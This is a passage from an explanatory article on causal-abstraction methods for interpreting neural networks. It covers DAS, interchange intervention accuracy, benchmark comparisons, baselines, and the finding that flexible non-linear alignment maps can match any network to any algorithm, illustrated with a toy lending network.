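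The theory also says that edits count as interventions on separate variables only if they meet two conditions. Editing two different variables must give the same result in either order, and editing one variable twice must give the same result as the second edit alone. Perpendicular directions meet both conditions. If a researcher instead assigned one variable to n1 and another to the direction (n1 − n2)/√2, which is at 45 degrees to n1, setting either variable would change the other, and the order would matter.

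The proof covers any invertible function, including non-linear ones. Geiger and colleagues used only rotations in 2023 because non-linear functions are harder to compute, and because they thought the linear connections inside networks made non-linear functions unlikely to be necessary.

### The first experiments

The 2023 paper returns to the task of comparing two pairs of objects, this time with a trained network instead of one with hand-set weights. The network had three hidden layers and learned the task perfectly from 1.92 million examples, in which each object was represented by a random vector.

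The team first tested the high-level model with two variables, each recording whether one of the pairs matches. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 88% with one direction for each variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight. The best groups of whole neurons reached 60%. When the team replaced the learned directions with the neurons closest to them, IIA was 73%. Guessing gives 50%, so tests on whole neurons would have made a correct explanation look poor.

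A rival model, in which the network stores the first object until the end, never scored above 55%. The team also searched inside the subspace for "the first pair matches" for a copy of the objects. The search reached only 51%, so the network had apparently computed whether the objects match and no longer kept the objects themselves there.

The same check had the opposite result for BERT, on sentence pairs that differ in one word, like those in the 2020 study. The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain "not". With 256 directions for each variable in BERT's ninth layer, IIA was 100%. But within the subspace for entailment, the team found smaller subspaces that encoded the identity of the words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The entailment subspace evidently represented the two words separately rather than the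 relation between them.

The same thing could happen in a lending network. If a layer held income in one neuron and debt in another, swapping both would pass every test for a − b, even though the network had not yet subtracted anything. Perfect IIA shows that the subspace contains enough information to determine the variable and that later layers use that information accordingly. Finding out whether the network has already computed the variable requires a further search inside the subspace.

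Two details make these results less clear-cut. The published IIAs are for the same pairs the team used to train the rotation, though it also tracked accuracy on separate test pairs. The paper also prints identical scores in both tasks for the search through groups of neurons, which looks like a copying error. For BERT, it is safer to compare with the neurons closest to the learned directions, which reached 51%.

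Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which solve the matching task no better than chance. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They took these results as confirmation that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, provided the layer isn't oversized. The same IIA is therefore weaker evidence in a very wide layer than in a narrow one, because the search has more accidental structure to work with.

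### Leaving fewer choices to the researcher

Later in 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size of each subspace along with its directions. They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, which was large for this kind of work at the time. Alpaca received a price and a range and had to say whether the price fell within the range. The high-level model that fitted well had two true-or-false variables:

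answer = (price > lower bound) and (price < upper bound)

The alignment also held when the inputs and the wording of the instructions changed. This was early evidence that the method could work on a general-purpose language model as well as on networks trained for a single task.

Researchers still had to choose the position in the text, which is awkward in a language model because the relevant word can appear anywhere in the sentence. HyperDAS, published in 2025, trains a second network that takes a description of a concept, selects the positions to change, and constructs the directions for the swap. Its developers reported the best results up to then on a benchmark called RAVEL. They also took precautions because a search method this flexible might insert new information into the model instead of finding what is already there.

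RAVEL, from 2024, measures whether a method can change one attribute of something without changing its other attributes. A typical prompt is "Paris is on the continent of". If a researcher copies the continent from a run about Tokyo, the model should answer "Asia". But if the prompt is about Paris's country or language instead, the same swap should leave the answer unchanged. A method that copies everything about Tokyo will fail this second half of the test. A test for race in a hiring model would likewise have to change race without changing qualifications.

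### Which methods find variables best?

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes part of RAVEL in a wider comparison of methods. One half of the benchmark concerns circuits, the sets of components and connections that a model needs for a task. The other half tests how well each method locates a particular variable from a given high-level model in the neural network. Researchers train the methods on one set of prompts, and the organisers score submissions to the public leaderboard on a private test set.

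They compared five ways of choosing what to swap:

- **Full vector:** copy all the activations at the chosen position.
- **Selected neurons:** learn by gradient descent which neurons to copy.
- **Principal components:** make the same kind of selection among the directions in which the activations vary most.
- **Sparse autoencoder features:** make the selection among a large dictionary of features that an earlier training run extracted from the model, without reference to any task.
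- **DAS:** learn new directions for the variable in question.

For multiple-choice questions, the high-level model first computes the position of the correct answer and then looks up the letter at that position. The prompts are designed so that copying each variable from the source to the base should produce a different output. Suppose the correct answer is the fourth of options A to D in the base and the second of options Q to T in the source. Copying the position should produce B, the second letter in the base, while copying the letter should produce R.

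These are some of the results for the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the average IIA across layers, with the IIA in the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Answer position, simple questions | Answer position, science questions | City's continent | City's country | City's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
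| Principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

DAS is ahead in every column. On most of the tasks, choosing among sparse autoencoder features worked no better than choosing among ordinary neurons. This result is more surprising, since many researchers had hoped that the features would be better units of analysis.

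The comparison favours DAS because it is the only one of the five methods that constructs its directions from the high-level model, and it is trained to maximise the same swap accuracy that the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues therefore call its success unsurprising and treat its score as a standard for methods that work without this help. Someone who doesn't yet know which variable to look for can't run DAS, but can still get candidates from a sparse autoencoder.

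DAS does not always perform best. For the answer letter, copying the full vector reached 100% in the best layer of both Llama and Google's Gemma 2, because in some layers the answer is all that matters at that position. On science questions, DAS reached only 94% in Gemma for the same variable. In GPT-2 Small, where the task was to separate a name's identity from its position in the sentence, DAS had only a slightly lower error on position than selected neurons did (2.20 against 2.22). No method did well on the carried one in two-digit addition.

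The absolute scores matter more to anyone who wants to use the method. Even in the best layer, about a third of the swaps for a city's country failed in both Llama and Gemma. Countries, continents and languages are closely related, as are race, names and neighbourhoods, so the method may not separate them cleanly.

### Do the variables help to predict behaviour?

A subspace that carries a variable the network uses should be useful for more than passing swap tests like those it was trained on. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a subspace can help predict when a model will get an unfamiliar question wrong. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, with five tasks that included the price question from the Alpaca study. They made the prompts unfamiliar by changing details that shouldn't matter.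 For example, when they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts with a subspace V that DAS found using ordinary prompts. Given a new prompt, it copies the value of V from the new run into the runs of several old prompts that the model had answered correctly. The score is the share of these swaps that come out as the high-level model predicts:

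score = (1/m) × Σ 1[ N(old prompt i; V ← V(new prompt)) = predicted answer i ]

Suppose the model outputs "yes" to a new price question. If it reached that answer in the usual way, V should carry the value "above the lower bound". Copying V into the model's run on an old prompt where the price was too low should then change "no" to "yes". If the old answer doesn't change, the model probably reached its new answer in some other way, and that new answer is less likely to be right. Researchers can run this test without knowing the correct answer to the new question.

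The team compared this score with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to separate correct from incorrect answers. The measure of success was the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the price question, the results were:

| Method | Familiar prompts | Different currency |
|---|---|---|
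| Model's confidence in its first words | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On familiar prompts, the probe performed best of the three methods. When the currency changed, the probe became almost useless, while the method based on a causal variable performed nearly as well as before. Many features correlate with correct answers in a given dataset, but those the model relies on are more likely to remain informative when the data change.

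Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten kinds of unfamiliar prompt and improved the average by 13.84% over earlier methods. It did less well when the high-level model was only rough. For instance, the questions on a broad exam, which ranged from law to algebra, shared only their multiple-choice format, and confidence alone did slightly better on familiar questions (0.810 against 0.785).

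Huang and colleagues also found that subspaces with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, until IIA approached 100%. Some subspaces in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes those variables correctly even when it goes on to make a mistake. A high IIA for one step therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the computation will go as expected.

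### Newer searches

In 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild* used DAS to trace, layer by layer, how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. For each question type, the team trained separate subspaces for the two inputs (such as the starting month and the number of months to add) and the answer. Each subspace had up to eight directions, or up to 16 for times of day and ordinary sums. Just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, swapping either input worked more than 95% of the time. Just after the block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points and swapping the answer began to work instead, which indicates that the addition happens in that block.

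The team then used the subspaces for transfers that DAS had not trained them on. When they copied activations from the sum "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", which is month 14 if counting continues past December. Copying from a question about months into a plain sum produced the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Even when the model had named the wrong month, copying from that run produced the right sum 63% of the time. These transfers are more convincing than another high IIA on the original task, because DAS could not have fitted the subspaces to them.

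All of these methods start with a high-level model written by a person. That is reasonable for calendar arithmetic but harder for a network that predicts how proteins fold, since nobody knows what steps to expect. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level model from measurements of the low-level one. They assume that many low-level variables share the same causes and effects, so a few hidden factors can mediate their effects on one another. With n low-level variables and m factors, one n × m table records which variables influence which factors, and another table records which factors influence which variables. Together they replace an n × n table of direct connections.

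Saulus and colleagues prove that such factors form a causal abstraction of the original system. Under further assumptions, the measurements also determine the factors, up to simple changes such as relabelling. The main assumption is that each factor has some low-level variables that influence it and no other factor, and some that it alone influences, though nobody has to know in advance which variables these are. The team tested the theory on simulated systems with known answers, then examined what the method learned from one network trained on arithmetic. For a network that makes decisions about people, an auditor would still have to work out what each learned factor means.

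## What does an imperfect score show?

In tests on trained networks, IIA usually falls between chance and 100%. A score of 80% could mean that the explanation is exactly right for most kinds of input and useless for the rest, or that it is slightly wrong for all of them. The network might not even use the proposed variable. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know what a worthless explanation would have scored on the same swaps, how the researcher chose the swaps, and which of them failed.

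### The score for doing nothing

Many swaps shouldn't change the output, and these succeed even if the swapped activations have no effect. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024), which uses a version of DAS, therefore calculates a baseline by making the same comparisons without intervening on the network at all. It then rescales the score:

rescaled score = (IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

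A result of 0 means that the swaps did no better than leaving the network alone, and 1 means that every swap agreed. Three tests based on the toy lending network show why this matters, because all of them have an IIA of 75%:

| Test | IIA | Baseline | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a − b matters; copy h1 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| a − b and postcode matter; copy n1 in the rotated network | 75% | 62.5% | 33% |
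| Only a − b matters; a network that rejects everybody | 75% | 75% | 0% |

In the last row, the hypothesis predicts rejection in 48 of the 64 swaps, so a network that ignores its inputs and always rejects gets all 48 right. The problem gets worse as the outputs become less balanced. If an employer rejects nearly everyone and the hypothesis predicts rejection in 95% of swaps, the same network will score 95%.

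A researcher can bring the baseline down to zero by using only swaps that should change the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) did this when it used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic problems. Each swap was supposed to change exactly one digit of the answer, and only the exact predicted answer counted as a success. On held-out problems, IIA was 1.6% for one version of the model and 12.5% for another, even though the learned subspaces took up just over half the available dimensions. A test set full of swaps that shouldn't change the answer could have hidden this failure.

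When a network can only approve or reject, the test needs some swaps that should leave the decision unchanged. If every swap were expected to reverse the decision, any edit that reversed it would pass, whatever information the edit carried.

### Random directions and control tasks

A score well above the baseline can still be misleading if the network is reacting to the size of an edit rather than its content. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) changes a model's activations along a direction associated with the choice of language, then repeats the edits at the same size along random directions. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the original. If the random edits work just as well, the effect doesn't depend on the original direction. For DAS, the corresponding check is to swap a random subspace of the same size.

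*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* made the same comparison in four models, and random directions did substantially worse in all of them. It also measured side effects by applying each edit to a question about a third concept that the model had answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's own method scored 0.56 for the intended changes but made 21% of these other answers wrong. A simpler method based on averages made 6% wrong but scored 0.16. Neither method is better on both measures, and a single success rate would not show this.

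Researchers use "control task" for two different checks. The older one, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits to John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019, tests probes. The researcher trains one probe on the real property and another on random labels, then subtracts the second probe's accuracy from the first's. If the first scores 90% and the second 85%, most of the first probe's success comes from its capacity to fit patterns. The other check applies the same reasoning to an alignment search. The researcher runs the search on a meaningless variable or an untrained network to see how high it scores.

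*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) instead uses unrelated tasks as controls, such as multiplication and tests of memory or world knowledge. An intervention on logical reasoning should not affect performance on these tasks. The paper also measures how much the intervention changes the model's predictions for an ordinary passage of text. If a subspace fails these checks, it may be one the model depends on for almost everything.

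### Which swaps, and how many?

Asiaee shows how much the score depends on the choice of swaps. The experiment uses smaller versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits as explanations of the full network. In one version, a hidden layer keeps only the 256 of its 512 neurons whose activations vary most. Each swap gives every retained neuron a fixed chance of taking its value from another image. The small network and the full one agreed on 68.9% of swaps when that chance was one in two, and on 99.0% when it was one in ten.

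Under gentle swaps, the score of a version that kept a random half of the neurons rose from 52.1% to 95.4%, which makes 99.0% look less impressive than it would alone. The score also depended on the measure of disagreement. At a chance of one in two, comparing the networks' answers gave a clearly different score from comparing their probabilities, but at one in five or less the difference was within the statistical uncertainty.

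The more efficient version of Asiaee's confidence intervals, which stay valid under repeated checking, works like a series of bets. For each candidate value m of the true failure rate, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against m. After n swaps the capital is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m))

where each B is 1 if the swap failed and 0 if it agreed, and each λ is a stake chosen before seeing that result. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out m with 95% confidence as soon as it does.

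Suppose the gambler is testing whether the failure rate could be 10% and always stakes λ = −½, the largest bet allowed in that direction. Each agreement multiplies the capital by 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 1.05. After 62 agreements in a row, the capital passes 20 and the researcher can rule out a failure rate of 10% or more. In the experiment, Asiaee needed a similar number of swaps, 64, to certify that the version with 99.0% agreement was above 90%. A cruder interval that ignores how little the results vary needed 1,141.

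Adaptive sampling, which uses past failures to focus on the swaps most likely to fail, did not save effort overall. It took a median of 3,800 swaps to certify a borderline explanation, while plain random sampling took 1,217. To show that an explanation was poor, adaptive sampling took a median of 118 swaps and random sampling took 88, though adaptive sampling was quicker in three of five matched runs.

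The guarantee covers one score chosen in advance. A researcher who tries 30 layers and reports the best must correct for the 30 attempts, for example by allowing each layer only a thirtieth of the total error probability. The random half of the neurons also passed the 90% threshold, after 249 swaps. Asiaee acknowledges that certifying the estimate of a score doesn't establish that the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

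### Where the failures fall

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an explanation is mostly right or could be completely misleading when 70% of swaps succeed, since the average alone doesn't show which. In the toy lending network, the hypothesis that only a − b matters fails only for base applicants from postcode 1. A network that made random errors in a quarter of all swaps would have the same IIA, but there would be no missing variable to find.

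The bucketing method of Li and colleagues looks for such patterns in four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that failed swaps reflect on the explanation and not on the network's mistakes.
2. Find an alignment, for instance with DAS.
3. Draw a graph in which each input is a point, and connect two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted output. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finding the very largest group would take too long, so the search starts from the ten best-connected inputs and adds others one at a time.
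4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either labelled properties of the input or features from inside the network.

The eight applicants in the lending network form 28 pairs, of which 15 are connected under the hypothesis that only a − b matters. All four applicants from postcode 0 are connected to each other, while the four from postcode 1 have only one connection among them. This difference points to postcode as the missing variable, but the four applicants whose income and debt don't cancel out are also all connected to each other, so the graph alone isn't enough to decide how to describe the problem.

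Li and colleagues first tried the method on a version of GPT-2 Small trained to evaluate a logical formula. The input is a sequence of six tokens, and three comparisons between tokens give the truth values o1, o2 and o3. The correct answer is

o5 = (o1 and o2) or o3

They deliberately began with a poor high-level model that had no intermediate steps, only the final answer, o5. DAS aligned o5 with a direction in the seventh layer, at a position before the end of the prompt, and the IIA was about 78%. Bucketing the inputs showed that the alignment worked when "o1 and o2" was false. For those inputs, the formula reduces to o3, so a direction that carries only o3 appears to carry the whole answer.

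A calculation supports this reading. Suppose the direction carries only o3, and each comparison is true half the time, independently of the others. If o3 is true in the source, the swap always succeeds. If it is false, the swap succeeds when "o1 and o2" has the same value in both inputs, which happens 62.5% of the time. A direction that never carries the proposed variable would therefore have an expected IIA of 81%, close to the observed figure.

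The team then added "o1 and o2" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which also separated o1 from o2. They concluded that the network follows the formula as written rather than the equivalent formula (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3).

A second task gave Gemma 2 2B ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and required it to output the name of the person who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the name from that position. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, but not for the six in between, a pattern earlier researchers had found by inspecting each position. Classifiers could pick out new inputs for which it held. IIA was 90% among inputs selected by position and 98% among those selected by internal features.

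The third task used RAVEL to look for a representation of the language spoken in a city in Llama 3.1 8B. A version of DAS trained to change the language without changing other attributes scored only 14.3% on held-out cities. Bucketing produced one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, while swaps between languages mostly failed.

Those 98% scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Copying the language of one English-speaking city into another shouldn't change anything, so a swap that did nothing would score just as well. The same caution applies to the second group in the logic task, where "o1 and o2" is true and so the answer is always "true". A group of inputs with identical answers will pass almost any swap test, so each group needs its own baseline in addition to the one for the whole dataset.

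### Different explanations for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues use different high-level models for different groups of inputs. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested what each layer represented. Up to layer 4, the numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the network had added all three. In between, no hypothesis about a partial sum fitted perfectly. They interpret this to mean that the network moves from one stage to the next at different layers for different inputs. A combined model can then treat the first two numbers as already added for some inputs and still separate for others.

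Such a model needs a fallback for inputs that no hypothesis explains. The fallback has a single intermediate variable, the final answer, and it scores 100% at every layer because it makes no claim about how the network reaches that answer. Anyone could therefore get a perfect IIA by assigning every input to it. To prevent this, Pîslar and colleagues report two numbers. Faithfulness is IIA, and strength is the share of inputs assigned to a model other than the fallback:

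strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the fallback / all inputs)

A second experiment, on logical expressions, compared strength at several levels of faithfulness. When every swap had to succeed, single models covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while two combinations of models covered 75% and 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, every model covered every input, even though some of the models describe different computations. For this network, an IIA of 80% therefore didn't distinguish between the explanations.

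The combination is stronger, but it doesn't explain why the inputs are divided as they are, because the search only assigns each input to whichever model passes the swaps. In the lending network, a researcher might find that "approve when a − b is at least 1" covers half of the applicants and "approve when a − b is at least 0" covers the others. This combination is correct, but it becomes a useful explanation only when someone notices that each half contains the applicants from one postcode.

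### Testing what the explanation leaves out

The tests so far intervene only on the parts of the network to which the explanation assigns a role. But an explanation also implies that the other parts don't matter, which is a substantial claim when those parts make up most of the network. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies how well different measures detect false explanations, including those that leave out something important.

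They assembled ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a 1970s processor and a small transformer compiled from a sorting program. They also made invalid explanations for each system, for example by reversing a rule. They then tried more than thirty metrics. A good metric had to give valid explanations an error of at most 0.10 and invalid ones an error of at least 0.15.

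Metrics that compared ordinary outputs, responses to changed inputs, or the information in the system's internal states (as probes do) were unreliable. Only some of the metrics based on internal interventions consistently separated valid explanations from invalid ones. In six further experiments designed to expose particular faults, IIA detected the faults in two.

One fault that swaps missed was a backup path. The explanation runs from X through M to Y, but the system also has two unmapped variables, a and b, and switches Y on whenever they differ. They never differ in normal operation, so swapping M always gives the predicted result. In another experiment, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. After a swap, both return 2x + 3, where x is the input that supplied the value of m. But setting m directly to 6 makes the system return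 9 and the explanation return 7.

This second miss is arguably harmless in a neural network, because the explanation has m in the wrong units and nobody knows in advance what units a hidden layer uses. Omitting the backup path, however, is a real flaw in the explanation.

The team's own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), detected all six faults. To compute one version of it:

1. Choose some high-level variables at random and draw a value for each.
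2. Choose activations that translate to those values, and set the network to them.
3. In some of the trials, also overwrite the unmapped variables with random values. The high-level model stays as it is, since the explanation implies that these variables have no effect.
4. Run both models, translate the network's result to the high level, and measure the distance between the two.
5. Average over many trials.

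In symbols, with νᵢ for the high-level intervention in trial i, μᵢ for the corresponding intervention on the network, τ for the translation and d for the distance,

CAE = (1/n) × Σ d( H(νᵢ), τ(N(μᵢ)) )

Zero means perfect agreement, so lower scores are better, unlike with IIA. Without step 3, the measure did not detect the backup path and one other fault.

Step 3 would also help in the hardest case for the lending network, where every applicant in the data lives in postcode 0 and all swaps support the hypothesis that only a − b matters. Suppose each trial sets D to −1, 0 or 1 and overwrites h2 with 0 or 1, with all combinations equally likely. The network and the hypothesis disagree when D is 0 and h2 is 1, so the CAE is one in six, and the auditor discovers the effect of postcode without data on applicants from postcode 1.

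But the auditor has to choose sensible values. Setting h2 to 5 would make the network approve everyone, even though no applicant could produce that activation. Méloux and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in one experiment, where overwriting unmapped variables raised the error of a valid explanation and made the invalid one harder to spot.

Two other limits affect how far the result applies to trained networks. Unlike interchange interventions, CAE requires value functions, which the team wrote by hand for each system. At most two of the ten systems have any unmapped variables to overwrite, so the evidence for step 3 comes mainly from two purpose-built experiments.

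For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a valid explanation from an invalid one. Rare faults take more interventions to find, in proportion to their rarity, whatever the size of the network. If an explanation fails in one intervention out of a thousand, a researcher needs about 3,000 random interventions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If those failures all involve the same small group of applicants, the explanation could be wrong for every member of that group and still have an IIA of 99.9%.

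## Can any network be matched to any explanation?

Even a score of 100% on every possible swap can mean very little if the search for an alignment had enough freedom. DAS can only rotate a layer's activations, but the theory behind it accepts any invertible function as an alignment map, including complicated nonlinear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with this freedom, and under five assumptions, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task.

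### A false explanation with a perfect score

The toy lending network shows how this can happen. Its decision depends on h1 + h2, while h3 holds a copy of the applicant's group and has no effect. Suppose someone proposes a strange high-level model with one intermediate variable, M. If the applicant qualifies (a − b + p is at least 1), M equals the applicant's group, which is +1 or −1. Otherwise, M has the opposite sign. The last step approves the loan if M equals the applicant's group.

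This model gives the right decision for every applicant, because group enters twice and cancels out. But it describes the network incorrectly, because nothing after the hidden layer uses group. There are 16 kinds of applicant, counting group, and 256 ways to pair a base with a source. Copying any combination of whole neurons gives the predicted decision in exactly half of the pairs, no better than guessing.

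Now translate the hidden layer into three new coordinates:

u = (h1 + h2 − ½) × sign(h3), v = h2, w = h3

Here sign(h3) is −1 if h3 is negative and +1 otherwise. This is a legitimate alignment map because u, v and w determine h1, h2 and h3. The coordinate u is positive exactly when M is +1.

For example, two applicants may both have income, no debt and postcode 0, with the base in group −1 and the source in group +1. The network approves both, with u = −½ for the base and +½ for the source. Copying the source's u into the base run and translating back changes h1 + h2 − ½ to −½, because w is still −1. So h1 + h2 falls from 1 to 0, and the network rejects. The high-level model also rejects, because M is now +1 and the group is −1. The network and the model agree on all 256 pairs, so IIA is 100%. An auditor who saw only this result would think the network compares something with the applicant's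 group before it decides.

In fact the map makes that comparison when it translates back, using the base applicant's group to decide which side of the threshold the sum should fall on. It can do this only because h3 holds the group, so the group passes a test meant to detect information the network uses, even though the network doesn't use it.

A linear map cannot do this. A linear swap can use the difference between the two applicants' groups to push the sum up or down. But if it pushes the sum up when the source is in group +1 and the base in group −1, it pushes the sum down by the same amount when the groups are reversed. Under the high-level model, the decision is the same in both of these cases and the opposite when the groups are equal. At least one case in four therefore fails, so no linear map can score above 75%.

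### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual runs of the network, including runs with earlier swaps. It needs five assumptions:

1. **The inputs are countable.** One could in principle list them as number 1, number 2 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. **No layer loses information about the input.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations.
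3. **Every output stays within reach.** From each layer, some setting of the activations makes any given output the clear winner.
4. **The algorithm fits into the network.** There are enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to give each variable its own, with at least one left over in every layer.
5. **The network solves the task.** It gives the correct output for every input.

The second assumption is the most demanding. The toy lending network violates it, because an applicant with neither income nor debt produces the same activations as one with both. No map could therefore align its hidden layer with an algorithm that uses income on its own. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with random weights satisfies the assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small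 trained network and found no two that produced the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though earlier research suggests that this is rare.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. It relies on the fact that there are far more real numbers than inputs:

1. Only countably many activation vectors ever occur in a layer. Give each a unique code in every coordinate of the translated layer. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole vector, so one can work out the value of any high-level variable from whichever coordinate stands for it.
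2. Swap one coordinate. The layer now contains the source's code in one place and the base's code in the others, which usually never happens in an ordinary run.
3. Look up what the algorithm outputs for this combination.
4. Translate the combination back into an unused activation vector that makes the later layers produce that output. By the third assumption there is at least one suitable vector. Small changes to it leave the output the same, so there are uncountably many, and the supply never runs out.

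Such a map is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect information about the network and its hidden states. The theorem proves that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of swaps or that it would work on new inputs.

### What flexible maps achieved in practice

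To find out, the team compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they are and searched for the best group of neurons for each variable. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network that can be run backwards exactly and becomes more flexible with more or wider layers. They measured IIA on swaps not used to train the map.

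The first experiment used the task from the original DAS study, comparing two pairs of objects, and a similar small network that solved it almost perfectly. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that checks each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in the original study. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so the drop with linear maps is not enough to conclude that the network has finished using the algorithm's variables by the third layer.

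The team also aligned the algorithm with networks that had random weights and could not do the task. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%. In 2023, linear searches had failed to raise IIA in small untrained networks, so allowing more flexible maps removed one of the main safeguards against meaningless results.

Another experiment had a known right answer. The network received six objects in three pairs and had to output "true" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did too. Two algorithms give this result:

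- **And-Or-And** checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and outputs "true" if either check succeeds.
- **And-Or** checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether the first or the last pair does, and outputs "true" if both checks succeed.

Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the variables of And-Or-And in their second layer. When they applied linear maps to that layer, And-Or-And scored perfectly and And-Or only about 75%. In networks trained on And-Or, And-Or scored perfectly and And-Or-And about 65%, so the correct algorithm had the higher score both times. With RevNets instead of linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both kinds of network, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm was correct.

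The team then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The high-level model has a single variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Using RevNets, the team nevertheless found an alignment in models of every size, and the alignment was perfect in all the models that still had random weights. It was less accurate in the fully trained versions of the two smallest models.

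The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer RevNets reached that level only later in training, and linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model. The linear scores followed the model's accuracy much more closely than the RevNet scores did, but they sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task itself.

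These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because IIA measures only the output after a swap, so a map can correct the network's mistakes. Swapping an input with itself would reveal this, because an invertible map then returns the original activations and the network gives the same wrong answer as before.

Flexible maps did not always succeed. A third algorithm for comparing the two pairs of objects stores the first object until the end, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The RevNet scored below 55% even on its 1.28 million training swaps. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on them, which suggests that it could memorise a short list but lacked the capacity for the full lookup table.

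### Do new inputs expose a false match?

One objection to the theorem is that a lookup table should fail on inputs outside its training data. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on different names, the RevNet no longer found an alignment in the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the RevNet's IIA was still perfect and the linear map's was reasonably high. The match with the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names.

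This is good evidence for testing on different kinds of input. Testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough. In the experiments with pairs of objects, each object was a fresh random vector, so the test objects were new. The maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks, and close to 100% for an algorithm that the network had not been trained to use. For a lending network, an auditor would want to fit the alignment on some regions or types of loan and test it on others.

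Another reply is to limit how complicated a map may be. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which can also memorise a property if they are powerful enough. Besides control tasks with random labels, they proposed plotting accuracy against the probe's complexity and measuring the length of the shortest description of the probe and its errors. None of these proposals settled how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues expect no easier answer for alignment maps, and call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but allowing every map makes the test uninformative, and there is no agreed limit between the two.

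### Does a rock compute?

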